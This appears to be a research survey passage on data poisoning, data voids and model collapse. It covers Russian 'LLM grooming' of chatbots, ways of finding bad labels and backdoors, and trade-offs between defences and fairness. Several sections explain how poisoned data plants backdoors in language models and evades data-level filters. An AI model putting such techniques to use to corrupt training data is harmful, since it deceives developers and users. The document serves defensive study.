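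The most prominent case involves the Pravda network of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025, a research group called the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. The group named this tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers referred only to a "potential intent", since nobody had proof of what the network's operators wanted.

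A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported an apparent effect, with ten leading chatbots repeating the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). In October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and attributed it to data voids. The details of the NewsGuard audit in the table come from a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database.

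| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in 3 styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Other answers | 48.22% debunked the claim, 18.22% gave no answer | 95% did not support the claim |

The prompts explain at least part of the difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim in innocent, leading and malign styles. The malign prompts, which accounted for a third of the answers, were written as if by someone who wanted to spread the claim. Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that malign prompts were more likely to produce falsehoods, but that innocent and leading questions had also done so. Alyukov and colleagues asked direct questions such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and required a list of sources,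 which may have made false answers less likely.

The two audits also covered different claims. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's claims and added three well-known ones that the press had widely debunked, which should be easier for chatbots. Their other five questions matched stories too obscure to have been publicly debunked.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as false. NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that debunked a claim, so outsiders would need to see the answers to judge the second objection. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells AI companies data to protect their systems from such networks. That is a reason to want an independent repeat of the test with the same prompts, though it does not make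 NewsGuard's figure wrong.

The main evidence for data voids is the pattern of citations. Chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 of the 416 answers, including none of the 96 about the three well-known claims, 14 of the 160 about NewsGuard's claims, and 20 of the 160 about the obscure stories. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, citations should have appeared for the well-known claims too.

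This pattern fits the explanation, but 13 questions are too few to establish it. The researchers put each question to each chatbot eight times and usually got similar answers, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. Copilot, for instance, cited the network all eight times for three of the questions. Only five of the 13 questions produced any citations, and if those five had been chosen at random, there would have been about a 20% chance that none of the three well-known claims was among them.

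The citations also do not explain most of the false answers. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, only four did so to support a false claim. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet never cited the network. Its errors could have come from training data, other websites or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims, but they did not test for it.

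Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's weights. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered training data, but NewsGuard's summary refers to "retrieved data". All four chatbots in the later audit could search the web, and a chatbot that links to a page probably found the claim there while searching. If so, the propaganda reached the model as text in the conversation, not through training. To separate the two routes, auditors could repeat the questions with web search switched off, and also ask about stories that appeared after a model's training data ended, which it could not have learned in training.

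The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest, since NewsGuard's co-chief executive made a similar argument about missing news coverage in a commentary titled *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Deliberate manipulation and data voids are also compatible explanations, because a false story is easiest to plant on a subject that few credible sources cover. Suppose 150 websites republish the same false claim. They make up 99% of the material if two credible pages discuss the subject, but only 1.5% if 10,000 do. Search engines do not simply count pages, but they cannot return a correction that nobody has written.

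Alyukov and colleagues answer that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but it matters less to someone who asks about an Armenian laboratory, because the false story dominates that subject whether or not anyone planned it.

### Training on model output can thin the tail

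Data can also become sparser without an attacker. As AI models produce more of the text and pictures on the web, new models train partly on the output of older ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that repeating this process can cause "model collapse", in which models get progressively worse. Rare cases disappear first, and later models produce a narrower range of output that resembles the original data less and less.

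Chance alone can remove rare cases. Suppose each model learns the exact proportions in its training set, and each later model trains only on a random sample of the previous model's output. A kind of example expected to appear once on average in a sample has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it is missing, neither the model trained on that sample nor any later model can produce it. The table gives the probability that a kind of example has vanished after several rounds.

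| Expected examples in the first sample | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | less than 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

Real models do not reproduce the proportions exactly. If they favour typical output, rare cases disappear faster.

The calculation assumes that developers throw away the original data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that this is unrealistic, since people usually add new data to what they already have. In their experiments with language models and other generators, performance deteriorated when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but not when they kept the real data and all the earlier output. For a simple statistical model, they also proved that the error keeps growing if the data are replaced but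 stays below a fixed limit if they accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues likewise found that their language model deteriorated much less when they kept 10% of the original data in every round.

Keeping the real data prevents a rare kind of data from vanishing, since its original examples stay in the training set. Its share of the data still shrinks if models produce it less often than it occurs in the world. The remedy also does little for a subject that first appears on a web already full of generated text, because there is no earlier real data about it to keep. If fewer genuine examples of such a subject reach the training set, the argument about lethal doses implies that an attacker would need fewer planted ones, although neither research team tested poisoning.

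## How can bad or missing data be found and the errors reduced, and at what cost?

Developers can protect rare examples only if they know which ones they have. They also need to find wrong labels and planted examples. They can look for patterns in a model's mistakes or search the training set itself.

### Measuring errors for each subgroup

A tester can measure error rates by subgroup without seeing the training data. She sorts the test examples into subgroups and counts the mistakes in each. To measure an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, she needs roughly this many examples from the subgroup:

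$$n \approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

Measuring a subgroup's error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 examples. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, a random test set would need about 38,000 examples to include that many. It usually takes less work to look for members of the subgroup, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for their audit of face analysis. The number of examples needed grows quickly when features are combined. Two genders, six skin types and four age bands make 48 subgroups, which would take about 18,000 photos.

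This kind of audit shows where a model fails but not why. It also misses mistakes that the training and test labels share, and backdoors whose triggers do not appear in the test set.

### Finding wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning to find the wrong labels in their ten test sets. It has three steps:

1. Split the data into several parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. No model then judges an example it could have memorised.
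2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the models gave to the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Flag an example if the probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the most probable one counts.

For example, the models might give a photo labelled "dog" a probability of 0.7 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "dog". If the threshold is 0.6 for wolves and 0.9 for dogs, the method flags the photo as a probable wolf. Each class has its own threshold because models tend to give higher probabilities for some classes than for others.

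People still have to check the results. Only 51% of the labels that Northcutt and colleagues flagged were wrong, so deleting them all would have discarded almost one good label for every bad one.

Confident learning also needs most labels for each kind of thing to be right. In the training set where labellers marked 400 of 500 Shibas "fox", the models would give a Shiba a probability of about 0.8 for "fox" and 0.2 for "dog". Because 0.2 is far below any likely threshold for dogs, the method would miss all 400 wrong labels. If the threshold for foxes were below 0.8, the method would also flag the 100 correct labels as errors.

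### Tracing an answer to its training examples

When a model gives a wrong answer, a developer may want to know which examples taught it. The most direct test is to remove an example, train again and see whether the answer changes. Testing a million documents this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula:

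$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example and $q$ is the answer under investigation. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists, for each weight, how much the loss on $z$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and $\nabla L(q)$ is the same list for $q$. The Hessian $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change.

The idea is easier to see without $H$. For a network with two weights, the gradients might be (2, 1) for the training example and (3, −1) for the answer. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score of 6 − 1 = 5. The score is positive because a training step that lowers the loss on the example also makes the answer more likely. If the score were negative, that step would make the answer less likely.

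The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries. Researchers therefore use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), influence scores for language models can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples.

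Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples that influence methods score highly are the ones a model learned from. They trained pairs of small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on all the text, and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods picked out those sentences.

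The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The results also varied with the subject, model and method. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the 500 highest-scoring documents included any that supported the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one reason for such failures. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When each fact came from one document, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact came from 50 documents, TRAK found less than 10% of them. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced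 TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, and these methods average their scores over the whole document. The usual loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

When the model has learned a fact so well that $p$ is 0.99, the gradient on the left is only 1% of the one on the right, so the token that states the fact hardly affects the document's score. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

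An ordinary keyword search also did well in their test, because each invented fact had distinctive words. For a false claim about a named person or company, a developer should probably try a keyword search first. It would miss documents that influence an answer without sharing any of its words, such as insecure code that makes a chatbot recommend expired medicines.

Judging examples one at a time can also be misleading because examples affect each other. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned dataset failed to teach a backdoor by itself but taught it reliably once they mixed in clean examples of the same task. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the trigger or something else they share should produce the behaviour, and the clean examples make it clear that the trigger should. A developer who tested only the poisoned examples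 would conclude that they were harmless.

### Looking for backdoors in a whole class

Some methods examine all the examples of a class together. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) describes one that uses the features a trained network extracts from each example. It finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most, then scores every example by its distance from the average along that direction:

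$$\text{score}_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar{h})\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of features for example $i$, $\bar{h}$ is the average for the class, and $v$ is the direction. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Suppose a class of 1,000 "speed limit" photos contains 100 stop signs with stickers. Along one direction, the ordinary signs are at 0 and the stop signs are at 10, so the average is 1. The score is the squared distance from the average, which is 1 for the ordinary signs and 81 for the stop signs. The variance along this direction is 9, which may well be the largest in the class, so the method will probably find this direction.

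With only one stop sign among the 1,000 photos, the variance is 0.1. Differences in lighting would probably produce a higher variance, so the method would use the wrong direction. This makes a small amount of poison harder to find unless its features are very different from those of the clean examples. A group of unusual but correct photos can also produce a high variance.

No known inspection method catches all poisoned data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned data got past all 11 data-level defences they tried, including spectral signatures.

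People who download a finished model usually have no training data to inspect. For these cases, *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing whether a detector can recover the planted trigger. Some of the models score very differently from normal ones on tests of truthfulness, so an ordinary test can occasionally reveal a backdoor.

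### Remedies for sparse data

The most direct remedy is to collect more examples of what is missing. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiment, adding African faces to a training set that had none closed about 84% of the accuracy gap. Later additions help less. There may also not be enough examples of a rare disease or a language with few speakers.

Reweighting makes the existing examples of a small group count for more. To give $G$ groups equal influence on the loss, a developer multiplies the loss on each example in group $g$ by

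$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $n_g$ the size of the group. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would get a weight of about 21. Showing the network each group equally often has much the same effect. Together with stopping training early, it raised Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 88.0%. But the network still has only 56 pictures to learn from, and extra weight does little once it has memorised them. A wrong label in the group also counts 21 times.

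Developers often don't know which group each example belongs to, but they can use Just Train Twice (JTT) to guess. JTT trains a first model with strong limits on memorisation, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and shows them more often to a second model. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds, nearly as high as when the groups are known.

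Worst-group training changes the goal itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas this method minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

One method concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. If group A has a loss of 0.1 and group B a loss of 0.9, the network trains mainly on B until another group has a higher loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only if they also stopped the network from memorising every example. The developer has to know the groups in advance. If a group has a high loss because many of its labels are wrong, the method also trains the network to fit those labels.

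Artificial examples can supplement real ones. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi and colleagues added generated images to the real ImageNet photos and raised a standard network's accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points. That gain is for ImageNet as a whole. Rare things are likely to benefit less, because generators also do worse on them.

A language model can search for documents before it answers questions about rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) tested this method. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in the test, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat a much larger version of GPT-3 without one. On popular subjects, search sometimes made large models less accurate because it returned misleading text. In a data void, the tool may find only a false page.

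A model can also decline to answer when its data are too thin. In a 2025 post about hallucinations, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining.

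Image classifiers can decline to label an image when their confidence is low, and Google's removal of the "gorilla" label is an extreme version of this. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that declining uncertain cases can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. A network that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong about the people for whom the shortcut fails.

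### Remedies for corrupted data

Developers can prevent some corruption by recording where each example came from, when they collected it and who labelled it. Digital fingerprints can expose files that someone has replaced, but not files that were bad from the start. For text generated by another model, the record should name that model, because subliminal learning depends on which model produced the text.

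Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. General quality filters do little against careful poison, and code quality filters accepted nearly all of Poison Fountain's faulty files. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a filter for finding the trigger words of backdoors in text classifiers. The filter trains a temporary model, calculates how strongly each word pushes examples towards a given class, and removes examples that contain suspiciously influential words. The temporary model and the calculations add 19% to 32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run.

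Robust training keeps suspicious examples but limits the harm they can do. In the classifier that sets its threshold midway between two class averages, one planted example at 60 moved the threshold from 5 to 8. If the classifier used medians instead, the low class, with nine examples at 0 and one at 60, would still have a median of 0, and the threshold would stay at 5. An attacker would have to plant nine examples at 60 to move the median. Some methods for training one network on data held by many users apply the same idea to the weight changes each user sends. The drawback is that the example at 60 has no effect on the median even if it is a rare but correct "low" item.

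### Voting with a guarantee

An attacker who knows how a filter works may be able to design poison that passes it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the poison looks like. The defence splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

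Imagine that 250 models classify a photo, with 160 votes for "stop sign", 70 for "speed limit" and 20 for other signs. The most an attacker can achieve with one added example is to turn a "stop sign" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 44 such changes "stop sign" still wins by 116 to 114. A 45th produces a tie at 115, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. In general, the number of examples an attacker can safely add or remove is

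$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the two leading classes, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so 44 additions or removals correspond to 22 alterations.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many additions or removals the classifier could withstand and still get at least half of the test photos right.

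| Parts | Training photos per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

For comparison, the small Inception network in the random-label experiment correctly classified 85.7% of CIFAR-10 test photos after training on all of the training photos, though it had a different design. Splitting the data into more parts can even weaken protection, because poorly trained models disagree more and the winning label leads by fewer votes. On the easier task of recognising MNIST digits, 1,200 models together were 95.9% accurate and withstood 448 changes.

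Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change labels but not photos. Each model can then learn features from all the photos without labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 250 parts, this version reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 124 changed labels.

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the general method on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. A single network was 52.5% accurate, three voting networks 35.9%, and sixteen 18.3%. Sixteen votes can guarantee protection against at most eight changes to the training set of 1.28 million photos. The voting networks were smaller, so training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network. But classifying 50,000 photos took them about eight times as long as it took the single network.

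Voting can also help beyond what it guarantees. When Wang and Feizi planted 1,281 photos with a one-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked 67.4% of the time against the single network and 0.35% of the time against sixteen voting together. When the trigger was a large black square, the backdoor worked almost every time against both, with only 384 planted photos.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues show that, if the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds, voting with the most efficient possible learner is within a constant factor of the best defence, so there may be little room for larger improvements.

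Voting is a poor way to protect rare classes. If a training set has five correctly labelled Shiba images and a developer divides it among 250 models, at least 245 of them are trained without any Shiba images. Those models will probably vote "fox", and the guarantee then applies to the wrong answer.

### When one remedy undoes another

Filters meant to remove poisoned data can also remove rare genuine examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, a filter that repeatedly discards training examples whose gradients are unlike those of the rest. In several attacks on Waterbirds and CelebA, it removed almost all the poison but also most of the smallest genuine group. In a test on a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% when the filter ran normally and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from discarding rare examples. Average accuracy was 94% both times, so a developer who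 checked only the average would have missed the loss.

Filters for web text can also make data on some groups sparser. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a dataset whose makers had tried to remove offensive text by deleting every page that contained a word from a banned list. According to a program that estimates dialect, this filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some that were neither sexual nor offensive.

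Privacy-preserving training does not delete anything, but it limits how much a network can learn from any one example. The standard method shortens every gradient that is longer than a limit $C$ and then adds random noise:

$$g \;\rightarrow\; g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}$$

With a limit of 1, a typical example whose gradient has length 0.5 keeps its full effect. A rare example that the network still gets badly wrong might have a gradient of length 10, which the method scales down to 1. The noise also harms small groups more, because it averages out over fewer examples. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) found that this training lowered accuracy most for small groups. For instance, a network that classified gender lost more accuracy on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones. The same limits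 can make poisoning harder, because a planted example also loses much of its effect.

Remedies for sparse data can also help an attacker. If someone adds 48 poisoned pictures that look like waterbirds on land to the Waterbirds dataset, those pictures make up 1% of the training set but almost half of that group. If the developer then weights the four groups equally, the 48 pictures account for about 11.5% of the loss.

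Chang, Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this with records of criminal defendants in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020). They trained simple classifiers, some of which had to make errors at nearly the same rate for Black and white defendants. The attacker could choose which genuine records to add, but could not invent records or change labels. In the most effective attack, most of the added records came from the smallest subgroup.

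The attacker added records equal to 10% of the clean data. The gap in error rates on new cases rose from 6 percentage points to 37 for classifiers with the fairness rule. Classifiers without the rule had a gap of 26 points under a comparable attack, so the rule made the outcome less fair. The classifiers were not deep networks, and the attacker knew the clean data. The researchers had also removed hard cases from that data, so the figures may not apply to ordinary datasets.

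Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found the same conflict in deep networks with JTT, which trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong, including poison. They attacked it with backdoors, wrong labels for one subgroup, and Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack that had done best against networks trained from scratch. Poison made up 1% of the data, or 2% in the subgroup attack. The last two columns compare JTT when the researchers stopped it from repeating the poison with normal JTT.

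| Dataset and attack | Smallest group repeated | Poison repeated | Attack success, poison not repeated | Attack success, normal JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, backdoor | 96.7% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 94.6% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| Waterbirds, subgroup | 94.6% | 98.2% | 0.8% | 31.4% |
| Waterbirds, Witches' Brew | 96.2% | 100% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

The last row is weak evidence because each run had only five target photos. In the other rows, repeating the poison clearly made the attack work. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, mislabelled poison has a higher loss than any genuine group, so selecting examples by their loss cannot separate poison from genuine groups. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores have the same weakness.

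Combining a filter with a method such as JTT did not solve the problem. Strict filtering left too few minority examples for the second method to help, while lenient filtering left enough poison for it to amplify.

Some defences instead look for examples that a network learns unusually fast, since a trigger that always appears with one label is easy to learn. These defences would be less likely to remove minority examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues point out that poison is easy to learn only when there is plenty of it, and that a realistic attacker can often plant only a little.

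The researchers consider it more promising to compare the training data with a small trusted set that includes every group. Existing defences of this type use 10 to 1,000 clean examples, but these usually have the same mix as the training data and so include few examples from minority groups. The researchers did not test a balanced set, and it may be difficult to make sure it contains no poison.

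A person could also check the selected examples before a method repeats or deletes them. On Waterbirds, JTT's first model would select roughly 400 of the 4,800 pictures, which would take about an hour to check. This would expose wrong labels and visible triggers, but not clean-label poison. Even a small share of a dataset with billions of documents is too much to read, so developers would have to concentrate on the groups and subjects where mistakes do the most harm.

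### What official guidance and law require

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their 2025 taxonomy for NIST as voluntary guidance. They recommend cleaning training data, robust training and inspecting finished models. For datasets that consist of web addresses, they recommend checking downloaded files against published fingerprints. They warn that developers usually cannot maximise accuracy, robustness and fairness at the same time.

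The European Union's AI Act requires some of these precautions for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check the data for biases and gaps. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

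These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Neither article of the Act sets a maximum error rate or ranks one duty above the other. A developer whose filter removes both poison and minority examples will have to decide how much poison to leave in and how many minority examples to lose, and justify the choice.
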